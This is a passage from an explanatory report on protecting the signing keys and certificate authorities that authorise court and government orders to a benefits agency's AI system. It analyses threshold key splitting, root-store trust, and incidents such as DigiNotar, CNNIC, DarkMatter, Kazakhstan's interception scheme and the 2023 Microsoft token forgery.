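Three holders learn nothing, because for every possible value of s there is exactly one cubic that passes through their three points and reaches that height at zero. (In practice the computer does all this with remainders after division by a large prime number, so the size of a share gives no hint either.)

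With plain secret sharing, the whole key is on a single computer both when it is split into shares and when four holders later combine their shares to sign. An administrator of either computer could keep a copy, and dividing the key would then no longer protect it.

Threshold signatures remove the second moment. In the BLS signature scheme, for example, the signer turns the order into an element h of a suitable mathematical group and raises it to the power of the private key, so that the signature is hˢ. Each holder can instead raise h to the power of their own share and send off the result. Anyone can then combine the four pieces using the same numbers as before:

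(h^f(1))⁴ × (h^f(2))⁻⁶ × (h^f(3))⁴ × (h^f(4))⁻¹ = hˢ

The result is the same signature that the whole key would have produced, but nobody has assembled the key, and nobody can work out a share from the piece of the signature it produced. The verifier checks the signature against one ordinary public key.

The first moment needs a different technique, distributed key generation. Each of the seven holders invents a random cubic and privately sends every holder one point on it. Each holder then adds up the seven points, including the one from their own cubic. The totals lie on a new cubic, the sum of all seven, whose height at zero is the private key. No single computer has calculated that height. The holders also publish check values that expose anyone who hands out inconsistent points. With both techniques, the whole key never exists anywhere unless four holders decide to rebuild it.

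An agency could instead give the verifier seven separate public keys and require signatures from at least four of them. This is simpler, and it records who signed, which a threshold signature normally doesn't. But the verifier then stores both the list of keys and the required number, so an administrator could defeat the scheme by changing "four" to "one". The agency must also edit the list whenever it replaces a holder, and a malicious change made at the same time would look routine.

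Neither arrangement helps if the holders don't know what they are signing. If one IT office supplies all their screens, whoever controls that office can deceive four people as easily as one. Reading the digest aloud at the DNS ceremony is meant to guard against this, and it works because the digest comes from Verisign by a separate route.

### Four holders out of seven

Suppose that seven people hold shares of the benefits agency's root key and any four can sign. Over some period each has a 10% chance of coming under an attacker's control, through bribery, threats or theft, and what happens to one has no bearing on the others. The attacker can forge a signature with four or more holders. The probability of controlling exactly j of the seven is:

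C(7, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁷⁻ʲ

where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from seven. For exactly four this gives 35 × 0.0001 × 0.729, or 0.255%. Five adds 0.017%, while six and seven add almost nothing. The total is 0.27%, compared with 10% if a single person held the key. Dividing the key has cut the risk by a factor of about 37.

Now add a 5% chance that one actor controls all seven holders together, perhaps because the same minister appointed them. The risk becomes:

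0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.053

That risk is 5.3%, about nineteen times the earlier figure, and about 95% of it comes from the common controller. Even with seventy holders instead of seven, the risk would be at least 5%. A designer who has reached four of seven should therefore examine who chose the holders rather than add more.

The 10% and the 5% are invented, and nobody has good data for estimating either, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. If the chance of common control exceeds a fraction of a percent, it outweighs everything the binomial formula measures.

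An appointer doesn't need all seven seats either. Keep the 10% risk for everyone else and suppose that a hostile minister already controls some of the holders:

| Holders the minister controls | Others still needed | Chance of forging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 | 0.27% |
| 1 | 3 of 6 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 34% |
| 4 | None | 100% |

A minister who fills two seats is already almost as dangerous as an attacker facing one independent keyholder. A rule that no appointer may fill a majority of the seats would still allow the minister three, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of forgery.

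### Forgery against paralysis

Four of the seven holders can also stop the scheme by refusing to take part, because the remaining three can't produce a signature. In general, with n holders and a threshold of k, any n − k + 1 of them can block every order that needs the key. If the root key only certifies the authority below it, the agency won't notice at once, because existing certificates keep working until they expire.

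Raising k makes forgery harder and blocking easier. For seven holders, each with an independent 10% chance of falling under the attacker's control:

| Signatures needed (k) | Chance of forging | Holders needed to block | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 7 | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 15% | 6 | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5 | 0.018% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 4 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 3 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 2 | 15% |
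| 7 | 0.00001% | 1 | 52% |

Requiring every holder to sign gives each one a veto and makes it more likely than not that someone will deliberately block signing. Requiring four of seven balances the risks of forgery and blocking only if attackers are the sole cause of blocking. Holders also fall ill, lose cards, miss flights and resign. If each has a 20% chance of being unavailable for any reason, the chance that at least four are missing rises to 3.3%, about twelve times the risk of forgery. Absences also coincide, as they did in 2020.

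A larger group with a bare majority lowers both risks. Requiring seven of thirteen keyholders reduces each to about 0.01% under the original assumptions. It doesn't address the risk of one party appointing all the keyholders, and the agency would need thirteen people who will reliably turn up for a dull task year after year. The DNS keyholders have no contract requiring them to do so.

IANA's two thresholds make sense in this light. It needs the root key every quarter, so it requires only three of seven cards and relies on staff, safes and cameras for added security. It should almost never need to rebuild the backup key, so it can require five of seven shares, even though losing three would prevent recovery. The benefits agency could likewise set a low threshold for renewing an existing certificate authority and a high one for certifying a new authority, because a false authority could be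 used to impersonate any judge in the country.

Whatever numbers the agency picks, it has to count seats by who can appoint and dismiss their holders. A minister who can dismiss a holder and immediately name a successor controls that seat, however independent the current holder is. Staggered fixed terms slow a takeover of the seats, and so does leaving each appointment to a different body, such as a judges' council, an opposition party or an audit office. (Giving each branch of government its own key is a separate remedy.) Based on the table, a four-of-seven scheme should probably let any one body control only one seat, or two at most.

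The number of people needed to use the key also depends on the emergency procedure. If two employees may drill open the boxes when keyholders don't appear, the real threshold is two, because an attacker will target those employees. The agency still needs an emergency procedure, since a flu outbreak among the keyholders could otherwise stop it from certifying anyone. But it can require the procedure to take longer than a normal signing, begin with a public notice, and involve at least one person whom the agency's own management cannot dismiss.

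## Deciding which certificate issuers the AI will accept

Dividing the root key protects the benefits agency only if its verifier accepts no other root, and many verifiers accept a large number. Every web browser relies on a list of trusted certificate authorities, called a root store, and accepts a website's certificate if its chain of signatures ends at any authority on the list.

### Why the weakest issuer matters most

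In 2010 *Certified Lies*, by Soghoian and Stamm, counted 264 root authorities trusted by Microsoft, 166 by Apple and 144 by Firefox. The browsers trusted them all equally, so each could certify any website in any country. Bank of America bought its certificate from VeriSign, but nothing technical stopped another authority from issuing a second one to an impostor, and users would have seen the same lock icon. Windows users also couldn't easily learn whom they were trusting, because Windows Vista and Windows 7 displayed fewer than 15 authorities and silently downloaded others when a website needed them.

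An authority can also let others issue certificates by giving them an intermediate certificate. Kathleen Wilson, who helps run the list of trusted roots at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, counted more than 3,000 intermediate certificates beneath Mozilla's accepted roots in 2019.

Suppose that each authority has a 1% chance of capture over some period, independently of the others. If n authorities can certify a judge, the chance that an attacker controls at least one is:

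1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each authority had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 4.9% with five authorities and 76% with 144. The 1% is invented, and some authorities are much safer than others, but an attacker needs only one and will look for the weakest.

The solution is to limit what each authority may certify. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) examines a system in which a website's owner uses a domain name system record to name the authority allowed to issue its certificates. Authorities have had to check these records since 2017, but a captured authority can skip the check. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) also covers DANE, which lets the owner tell the browser directly which certificate to expect. The check is then done by the browser of the person who might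 be deceived.

Mozilla has also used the browser itself to limit what an issuer can certify. In 2013 a French government body made certificates that let it intercept encrypted traffic on its own network. According to Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015), Mozilla then restricted the French state authority, ANSSI, to websites under .fr and 12 domains for overseas territories. ANSSI could still have issued a certificate for a fake French ministry website, but Firefox would have rejected one for a German bank.

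### Ordering an authority to lie

Soghoian and Stamm argue that a government can order a certificate authority to make a false certificate, so it doesn't need to break into one. Governments already compel phone companies and email providers to help with surveillance. A certificate authority already has the necessary equipment and would only have to skip the identity check. Because browsers trust every authority equally, the target can be anywhere. A US agency could order VeriSign to issue a certificate for a fake Commercial Bank of Dubai website, even though the real bank bought its certificate in the United Arab Emirates. More likely, the agency would demand an intermediate certificate, which it could reuse for any website without the authority's knowledge.

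Some governments run their own certificate authorities. But a false certificate carries its issuer's signature, so anyone who found one could trace it to the government that issued it. A government that orders a private company to issue the certificate instead hides its own role.

Soghoian and Stamm had no direct evidence that any government had done this. They relied on governments' legal powers and on the marketing of Packet Forensics, an Arizona company that sold small, covert interception devices. They also assumed that a certificate authority cannot refuse a lawful order. Authorities had a reason to behave because browser makers could remove them, but in 2010 browser makers seemed reluctant to do so.

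This trick has since become riskier on the web because Chrome requires authorities to record their certificates in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency, where a website's owner can discover a certificate that it never requested. The benefits agency would have to build its own log. The government with the strongest motive to forge a judge's order is also probably the agency's own. A domestic authority must obey that government's orders, and switching to a foreign one would leave the agency relying on an authority that must obey another government.

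### CNNIC and the Egyptian firewall

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) ran root certificates that every major browser accepted. China's internet regulator administered CNNIC, and Firefox's acceptance of its root had set off what LWN, a technology news site, called a "firestorm of protest". In 2015 CNNIC gave an Egyptian company, MCS, an intermediate certificate that could vouch for any website. MCS put the private key in a firewall that intercepts encrypted traffic. When someone on MCS's network visited Google, the firewall made a false Google certificate.

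Langley (2015) reported in *Maintaining digital certificate security* that Google learned of the false certificates on 20 March. Mozilla then found that CNNIC had broken both its own published practices and Mozilla's rules, which required authorities either to restrict an intermediate certificate technically or to disclose it and have it audited. CNNIC had told Mozilla in 2012 that it never issued such certificates to outsiders. An auditor might well have missed the intermediate certificate in this case, because it lasted only 23 days and audits could sample as little as 3% of certificates.

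Nobody proved that the Chinese state had used the certificate to spy. GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, treated Google's discovery as proof that CNNIC was complicit in interception in *Evidence shows CNNIC and CAC behind MITM attacks*. CNNIC denied this in *Clarification on some media’s claim* (2015). After a joint investigation, Google and CNNIC both believed that the false certificates had stayed within MCS's test network.

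Google and Mozilla each decided what their own products would accept. Mozilla's policy let it remove any authority at its sole discretion and required it to act against "ongoing or egregious" practices, and Mozilla judged CNNIC's practice egregious. Firefox stopped accepting CNNIC certificates dated 1 April 2015 or later but still accepted older ones, so existing websites kept working. CNNIC wrote the dates and could have backdated new certificates, so Mozilla planned to publish a list of the existing ones that anyone could check against. Google stopped trusting CNNIC's roots, with a temporary exception for existing certificates.

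Richard Wang (2015), of the Chinese authority WoSign, complained that browser makers treated Western authorities more gently. Mozilla's history partly supports his complaint. In 2012 Trustwave, an American authority, admitted that it had knowingly issued two intermediate certificates for intercepting traffic, and Mozilla blocked only those two. But Mozilla then warned every authority that it might remove roots for issuing such certificates, and CNNIC acknowledged the warnings.

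### Removing an issuer on suspicion

DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates, asked Mozilla in December 2017 to accept four new roots. Thayer (2019) opened a public discussion in *DarkMatter Concerns*, noting that the company already issued certificates under another authority, QuoVadis. Reuters had just reported that DarkMatter ran a hacking operation for the Emirati government, breaking into iPhones and spying on the wife of a jailed activist.

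Wayne Thayer, who ran Mozilla's certificate policy, recommended in July 2019 that Mozilla reject DarkMatter's root certificates and block its existing intermediate certificates. Wilson agreed. *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal* (Rescorla, 2020) records the case. DarkMatter had confirmed that one man controlled both its security and certificate businesses. It had also passed two audits, and Thayer knew of no direct evidence that it had misused a certificate. DarkMatter denied the hacking allegation.

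Under Mozilla's policy, credible allegations were enough for it to refuse to trust an authority. Mozilla judges at its own discretion what risk an authority would pose to typical users, and it need not give reasons. Rescorla describes audits as "a floor, not a ceiling". Wilson compared accepting an authority to guaranteeing a stranger's large loan, which nobody should do without being very sure of the borrower, and wrote that the same caution might have prevented the trouble with CNNIC.

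DarkMatter appealed to Mozilla's board, but a committee of Mozilla's technical leaders heard the case and mainly considered whether Thayer's judgement was reasonable. The company objected that Mozilla Corporation earned about 93% of its revenue from search engine companies, some of which had an interest in the certificate business. The committee found the connection tenuous. It also rejected the argument that the Emirates were losing the right to run their own authority, because Mozilla's policy exists to protect users and Emirati citizens could get certificates elsewhere. Mozilla offered DarkMatter a limited role under a trusted authority that would keep the private keys and check who owned each website.

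Browser makers applied similar reasoning when they dropped TrustCor in 2022. According to TechSpot, the company had links to Measurement Systems, which distributed Android malware, until at least 2021, and a developer TrustCor hired had access to the malware's readable source code. The Benton Institute's summary, *Web browsers drop TrustCor Systems*, mentions ties to a US military contractor. TrustCor said it had no ongoing ties of concern, and nobody found a false certificate.

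Microsoft set a cut-off date of 1 November 2022 and Mozilla chose 30 November. Google (2023) followed in Chrome 111, citing a "loss of confidence". In its web security newsletter, Feisty Duck observed that there was "no smoking gun" and that TrustCor had answered Mozilla's concise questions with long, rambling messages. TrustCor's poor defence seems to have counted heavily against it.

Excluding an issuer on suspicion is reasonable when its customers can go to a competitor. At the benefits agency, the same rule would let whoever runs the list of accepted issuers block the courts' orders by raising doubts about the courts' only issuer. The agency should therefore require little evidence to refuse a new issuer and much more to remove an established one. It could also do what Mozilla did with CNNIC and reject only certificates issued after a cut-off date, so that judges' existing certificates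 keep working while the courts find another issuer.

### Kazakhstan's appeal to the user

Kazakhstan changed its communications law in November 2015 to require internet providers to use a "national security certificate" for foreign traffic. The government also asked Mozilla to accept a state root, but Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and it feared interception. After lawsuits, the government dropped the plan. In July 2019 it tried again through providers, who told customers to install a state root on their own devices. Once a customer had done so, a system inside the network could pose as a website, decrypt the traffic and pass it on.

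Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020) observed the system in operation in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan*. They connected to 6,736 servers in the country, naming popular websites as they did so, and looked for certificates signed by the state root. They found interception on the way to 7% of the servers when connecting from North America and 24% when connecting from inside Kazakhstan. Of the 10,000 popular websites they tested, 37 triggered interception, mostly social media and communication services. The system ran intermittently for 21 days.

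The measurements prove that interception took place. The motive is inferred from the targets, because the authorities said the certificate protected people from fraud, hacking and illegal content. Sundara Raman and colleagues saw no altered pages and could not learn how many people were affected. The government called the certificate optional, while a leading mobile operator told customers it was "necessary", according to The Express Tribune's *Google, Apple say protecting Kazakhs from govt snooping* (2019). People who didn't install it could not reach most of the targeted websites.

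Mozilla, Google and Apple blocked the root in August 2019, even for people who had installed it. When providers made the same demand with a new root in December 2020, the three companies and Microsoft blocked that one too. Erwin and Wilson (2020) announced the block in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan*, citing Mozilla's founding principle that privacy and security must not be optional. Interception continued, however, and *Kazakhstan*, a study by the censorship measurement project OONI, found it on at least 19 networks between 2021 and 2024. The interception used four roots that Firefox blocks.

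The browser makers were probably right to intervene, but they overruled computer owners about which roots their computers should accept. A developer who controls the AI's verifier could overrule the benefits agency in the same way.

### Who sets the rules for browsers

Certificate issuers and browser makers negotiate common standards in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. Issuers vote as one class, and companies whose software relies on certificates vote as another. A proposal needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and more than half of those cast by software companies, so neither class can pass a rule alone. In October 2026, 27 issuers voted on a proposal to remove some "high risk" wording from the Forum's rules.

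Browser makers have more power over the rules than their votes suggest. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) are not mandatory for an authority until software suppliers adopt and enforce them. A browser maker that loses a vote can still impose the rule it wanted as a condition of its own trusted list. An authority that refuses will lose its customers, because visitors to their sites will see security warnings. DarkMatter complained in its appeal that four organisations, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Apple, controlled access to the whole web through their lists.

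Under a recent rule, the maximum lifetime of a website's certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen key can be used, but they also let an issuer shut out a customer within weeks by declining to renew. A judge with a 47-day certificate would need the issuer to renew it about eight times a year.

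### The European Union's challenge

European lawmakers have tried to move some of this power from browser makers to public authorities. The eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identification in the EU, lets nationally supervised companies issue "qualified" certificates that name the person or company behind a website. Under the revised Article 45, adopted in 2024, browser makers must recognise these certificates and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. The article also forbids imposing requirements on these certificates beyond those in the regulation.

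A new Article 45a allows a browser maker to act against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. The browser maker must report them to the Commission and the national supervisor, and the supervisor investigates. If the supervisor leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to lift the measures.

While negotiators were still working on the text, the Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) called the wording ambiguous and noted that browser makers' requirements were stricter in some respects. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) summarises an open letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported by many security researchers. The group and the researchers warned that exempting some certificates from browsers' standards would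 make malicious ones more likely and stop specialists from responding quickly. They also rejected the assumption that an authority poses no risk if a government appoints and supervises it.

Article 45a seems to require that someone identify a faulty certificate before a browser maker acts. A qualified authority with the same owner and clean audits as DarkMatter could point out that nobody had identified one.

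In a statement accompanying the law's adoption, the Commission replied that browsers must recognise qualified certificates only to display the website owner's identity. In its view, browser makers keep their own rules for encrypted connections and the keys that secure them. A browser could therefore take the owner's name from a qualified certificate and use a second certificate, from its own trusted list, for encryption. A bad qualified issuer might then mislead people about who owns a website, but it couldn't intercept their traffic. Displaying the name may not help people, though. A speaker on a panel recorded by ISOC Live recalled that browser makers dropped a similar display around 2018 because it wasn't achieving its purpose.

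As of December 2026, the dispute is only partly settled. The Commission's 2025 implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, permits both standalone qualified certificates and ones bound to another certificate, and its preamble again refers to browser makers' freedom. The regulation applies from 6 January 2027, according to the text reproduced in *eIDAS*, an online guide to the rules. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) still wanted qualified authorities to be exempt from joining browser makers' root programmes.

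### Choosing a list for the AI

Browsers need long lists because they serve millions of websites. The benefits agency has to recognise only a cabinet, a legislature and the courts. Using the same invented 1% chance of capture, its options compare as follows:

| Design | Who could certify a false judge | Chance that an attacker can | If the judge's issuer stops work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open list of 144 issuers | Any of the 144 | 76% | The judge can use another |
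| Short list of five | Any of the five | 4.9% | The judge can use another |
| One issuer confined to each institution | The courts' issuer | 1% | The courts cannot renew until the agency accepts a replacement |

An open list is hard to defend because it gives more than a hundred organisations power over the courts' orders to provide spare issuers that the courts will never need. A short list keeps a few spares, but it lets the cabinet's issuer certify a false judge, and the cabinet is the institution most likely to want one.

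Restricting each issuer to one institution prevents this. The agency would store a separate trust anchor for each institution, along with the names it may certify. The verifier would then reject a judge's certificate from the cabinet's issuer, much as Firefox rejects certificates from ANSSI for German websites. The anchors need to be separate because whoever controls a single root above all three institutions could certify a second issuer for the courts.

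This design's weakness is that it depends on one issuer per institution. A second issuer, also limited to the courts, would help. If the verifier accepts a certificate from either issuer, the chance of forgery rises to about 2%, but the courts can still give the AI orders unless both issuers fail. If the verifier requires certificates from both, the chance of forgery falls to 0.01%, but either issuer can block a judge. Accepting either is probably better for the benefits agency, provided the agency can detect a false certificate before anyone uses it.

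The courts' issuers could be required to publish each new certificate in a public log, and the verifier would ignore it for, say, three days. A judge who found an unfamiliar certificate in their own name could object before it took effect, even if a government had secretly ordered the issuer to make it. Replacing a lost smart card would also take three days, so judges would need a spare.

The benefits agency must also protect the list itself. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), a design for registering AI agents, warns that whoever captures the governance of a root can authorise malicious participants without failing any signature check. It recommends requiring several parties to approve decisions and keeping audit logs. Changing the entry for the courts' issuer should require the consent of the courts and of at least one body that the cabinet doesn't appoint. Otherwise the cabinet could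 replace that entry without interfering with the issuer itself.

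## Protecting the systems that issue keys to officials

An issuer that may certify only judges can still certify an impostor if an intruder gets into its computers. In 2011 an intruder broke into the computers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture among notaries. DigiNotar issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and Dutch government services. The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch state, and published its final findings in *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

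### How the intruder reached the signing keys

DigiNotar kept its issuing servers in a room behind several locked doors, the last of which required a hand scan and a PIN. The private keys were in a hardware security module, and an employee had to insert a smart card and enter another PIN to activate them. The intruder never needed to enter the room:

1. On 17 June 2011 the intruder broke into two public web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws.
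2. A file on one of them contained the password to a database on the office network. The firewall allowed that connection, so the intruder could run programs inside the office.
3. On 1 July the intruder reached the secure network, which had no direct connection to the internet. Custom-made tools relayed remote-control sessions through the machines already captured.
4. All eight issuing servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's account opened every one of them. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, an interim report, adds that the password was weak enough to guess by brute force.
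5. After failed attempts from 2 July onwards, the intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

The smart cards should have stopped the last step. But DigiNotar's software used the same keys to sign many revocation lists automatically, so those keys had to stay active in the module. Anyone who controlled an issuing server could therefore use the module to sign certificates as well. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had inserted the cards. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could clear only one authority, which certified card payment equipment in shops, because its smart card had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the break-in.

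The benefits agency could avoid this by having the courts' issuer sign revocation lists with a separate key. The key that certifies judges could then stay inactive until staff gather to certify a batch of new judges. Certifying in batches would be hard for a commercial issuer with customers waiting, but a court system appoints few judges in a week.

DigiNotar also required two people to approve each certificate request. They approved requests in an administrative program, but the issuing software signed any request that reached it. The intruder bypassed the approval step by sending requests directly to the issuing software. Two-person approval would be much harder to bypass if both people signed each request with their own keys and the hardware module did not certify anyone without both signatures.

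By 20 July the intruder had issued at least 531 false certificates, 85 from one server and 446 from another. They carried names such as Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and Mossad.

### False certificates without a record

DigiNotar's daily check of issued certificates against its office records had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it immediately showed a mismatch. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find, hired a security firm and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. It didn't tell the government or Mozilla, although some of the certificates were for Mozilla's own website. Mozilla complained in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) that it hadn't been notified.

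DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites. From 4 August an attacker used it on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably by corrupting the directory entries that sent their browsers to Google. The attacker could read their email and steal their passwords. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Chrome had displayed because the false certificate failed an extra check Chrome made for Google's sites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

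A browser can check whether a certificate is still valid through the issuer's status service. Browsers at 298,140 internet addresses had checked the false Google certificate through DigiNotar's service, which reported it as valid. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and a sample of the rest came mostly from proxies and similar services that hide a user's location. The number of people affected is uncertain because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers didn't run the check. The published evidence points to an intruder in Iran but doesn't establish whether that person worked for the government.

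Investigators could not list every false certificate because of how DigiNotar kept its records. To revoke a certificate, an authority needs its serial number. The issuing software's log recorded the name on each certificate but not the serial number. The log was also on the captured servers, where the intruder had deleted database records. Of the 531 false certificates in the logs, investigators recovered 333. For the other 198, they had the name but not the serial number. They also found 236 serial numbers with no certificate, and could not match the two sets. Since the intruder could have erased other entries, there were at least 531 false certificates.

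The status service made the gap worse because it normally returned "good" when a browser checked a serial number that DigiNotar had no record of, as the standard of the time prescribed. A false certificate with no record therefore passed. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the service to return "revoked" for any serial number missing from its records of genuine certificates. This blocked false certificates that nobody had found, at least for software that used the service.

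One kind of false certificate could still have got through. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the issuing software might have been able to copy a genuine certificate, keeping its serial number and dates but substituting the intruder's public key. A browser's request to the status service identified a certificate only by its serial number, so the service would have returned "good" for both. They concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, including those dated before the break-in.

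The benefits agency has few enough signatories that its verifier could close this gap by keeping a list of the digests of all genuine certificates. It would reject any certificate not on the list, including a copy with a different public key. The agency would have to keep the list on a machine that the issuer's administrators can't alter, or an intruder could add the false certificate's digest. Fox-IT recommended similar protection for logs, which it said to store on a separate server behind a gateway that lets data in but not out. Whoever maintains the list could block a judge's orders by leaving off one digest, so judges would need a way to inspect their own entries.

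DigiNotar could have detected the intrusion through its own certificate status service. On 10 July, within two hours of the intruder making a false Yahoo certificate, somebody in Iran sent the service a request about it. Nobody was checking for requests about certificates that DigiNotar had never knowingly issued. An agency that runs a status service can monitor for such requests at almost no cost.

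### Publishing every certificate

The main technical reply to DigiNotar was Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that Chrome requires. A log computes a digest of every certificate and then combines the digests in pairs until only one is left. With four certificates, c₁ to c₄, and H as the function that computes a digest:

- H₁₂ = H(H(c₁) followed by H(c₂))
- H₃₄ = H(H(c₃) followed by H(c₄))
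- Top digest = H(H₁₂ followed by H₃₄)

The log signs the top digest and publishes it. To prove that it contains c₃, the log needs to supply only H(c₄) and H₁₂. Anyone can compute H(c₃), combine it with these two digests and check that the result matches the top digest. Doubling the number of certificates adds only one digest to the proof, so a log with a million certificates needs about 20 digests per proof.

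If the log's operator removes or changes a certificate, the top digest changes, and outsiders who kept the old digest can detect this. A dishonest operator could still show different top digests to different people, so those who monitor the logs need to compare the digests they have received.

Usually, an issuer sends a certificate to a log and gets back a signed promise to include it, normally within a day. Browsers reject certificates that lack such promises from logs they recognise. An intruder must therefore either publish the false certificate or have browsers reject it. If this system had existed in 2011, Google could have found the false certificate by about 11 July, more than three weeks before the large-scale interception began.

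Even after a false certificate is published, browsers accept it until someone notices it, establishes that it is false and gets it revoked. That delay is more dangerous at the benefits agency, where one false order could stop 30,000 payments in minutes. The three-day wait for new judges' certificates is meant to cover the delay.

### Replacing an issuer that the state depends on

DigiNotar also issued certificates under the Dutch state's own root. Government bodies used them for services including citizens' logins, vehicle registration and property records. In late August the government believed these certificates were safe, and Mozilla agreed to its request to exempt them when Firefox stopped trusting DigiNotar.

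On Friday 2 September Fox-IT reported that the intruder had also reached the server that issued the state certificates. Fox-IT had no proof of false state certificates, but nobody could explain two serial numbers on that server. The interior minister, Donner, later told parliament that even 2% uncertainty was enough for the government to treat the certificates as wholly unreliable, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (2011), a record of question time. The government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar that weekend, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

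Yet the Dutch government also needed DigiNotar to keep running. Its letter to parliament of 5 September, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), explains that suddenly ending all use of the certificates could seriously disrupt automated traffic between computers. After talks with DigiNotar's parent company, the state took over the certificate systems overnight, and DigiNotar's board appointed an operational director to act on the state's behalf. The state could then retire the certificates in stages and watch for misuse.

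*De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a study by the government's audit service, approves of the takeover but calls it a leap in the dark because its legal basis was not fully settled. The state was fortunate that the parent company cooperated. If the courts' issuer had a hostile owner, the benefits agency might spend weeks in litigation before anyone could enter the server room. The agency could avoid some of this by including in the contract a right to take over the systems and the conditions for using it. The courts, not the cabinet, should exercise that right at their own issuer, since a cabinet could use a small security incident as a pretext for taking control.

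According to Dirkx, the government had no list of which public bodies used DigiNotar's certificates, or for what, and had to compile one during the crisis. Supervision relied heavily on an outside auditor, who had last reported in March 2011 and never made surprise visits. The telecommunications regulator, OPTA, had not yet asked for that report. DigiNotar's contract required it to disclose serious incidents, but the government learned of this one from Germany's computer emergency team.

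### Microsoft's one-week delay

*More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) confirms that Microsoft delayed a Windows update in the Netherlands for a week "at the explicit request of the Dutch government". Press accounts mistakenly described it as a browser update. The update blocked every authority that DigiNotar owned or managed. Microsoft had already removed two DigiNotar roots from its trusted list on 29 August, which protected users of Windows Vista and later versions. Computers elsewhere received the update automatically from 6 September, and those in the Netherlands from 13 September, although Dutch users could install it manually sooner.

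The delay gave public bodies a week to replace their certificates but left Dutch computers without the full protection during that time. This was probably a sensible trade because so many services relied on the certificates. The Dutch state owned the root above its certificates, but it still had to ask Microsoft, an American company, to keep accepting them. Microsoft could have refused because it controlled the verifier on most of the affected machines.

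A second Dutch government letter, dated 16 September, reports only limited disruption once the update arrived. A few municipalities had trouble with their online services. Some organisations blocked the update themselves to gain more time. The bar association had already decided that lawyers would exchange documents with the courts on paper.

On 14 September, OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures, which obliged the company to revoke the certificates for those signatures within two weeks. The interior ministry had wanted to replace them gradually. Dirkx reports that affected parties, including other government bodies, took OPTA to court. Another letter from the Dutch government (2011) describes the special arrangements officials had to make to keep electronic traffic running for a while between the land registry, notaries and bailiffs. A court declared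 DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

*Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), judged the national response effective. It also found that the team at the centre of the response did not appear in any plan and had formed during the crisis. Dirkx adds that luck helped, because the worst news came on a Friday, which gave officials a weekend to act, and many of them had just taken part in a cyber exercise.

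Dutch lawyers could switch to paper because court staff could still read it, but the benefits agency would be less able to improvise because its AI would ignore a paper judgment. If the courts have a second key issuer, the agency should practise switching judges to it before an emergency. It should also keep a few staff who can make urgent payments on a written court order.

### A stolen key and an incomplete check

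In 2023 intruders whom Microsoft linked to China read US officials' email without breaking into a certificate authority. When someone logs in to an online mailbox, one of Microsoft's servers signs a token, a short message that identifies the user. The mail server then accepts the token in place of a password. The intruders had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and they used it to forge tokens in other people's names.

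That key should not have opened any government mailbox, but the mail system checked only that the signature was valid, not whether a consumer key could be used to sign in to an organisation's account. The intruders read the mail of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, among others. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 from unusual entries in a detailed access log, which Microsoft then charged extra for.

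The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. The company had replaced such keys by hand until 2021, then stopped after the process caused an outage, so a key created in 2016 was still valid in 2023.

Certificate Transparency would not have helped, because the intruders made tokens, not new certificates. The missing check resembles the one that confines each issuer to its own institution. Writing that restriction into a certificate or a list has no effect if the verifier's programmers forget to enforce it, and tests with forged signatures won't reveal the omission. The benefits agency should also test its verifier with genuine signatures from the wrong keys. For example, it could submit a court order signed with a valid cabinet key, or a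 judge's certificate from the legislature's issuer, and confirm that the verifier rejects both.

An expiry date for every signing key would limit the damage from an unnoticed theft. The agency would need to rehearse replacing keys, or its staff might stop replacing them after the first outage, as Microsoft did.

### Issuing a genuine key to an impostor
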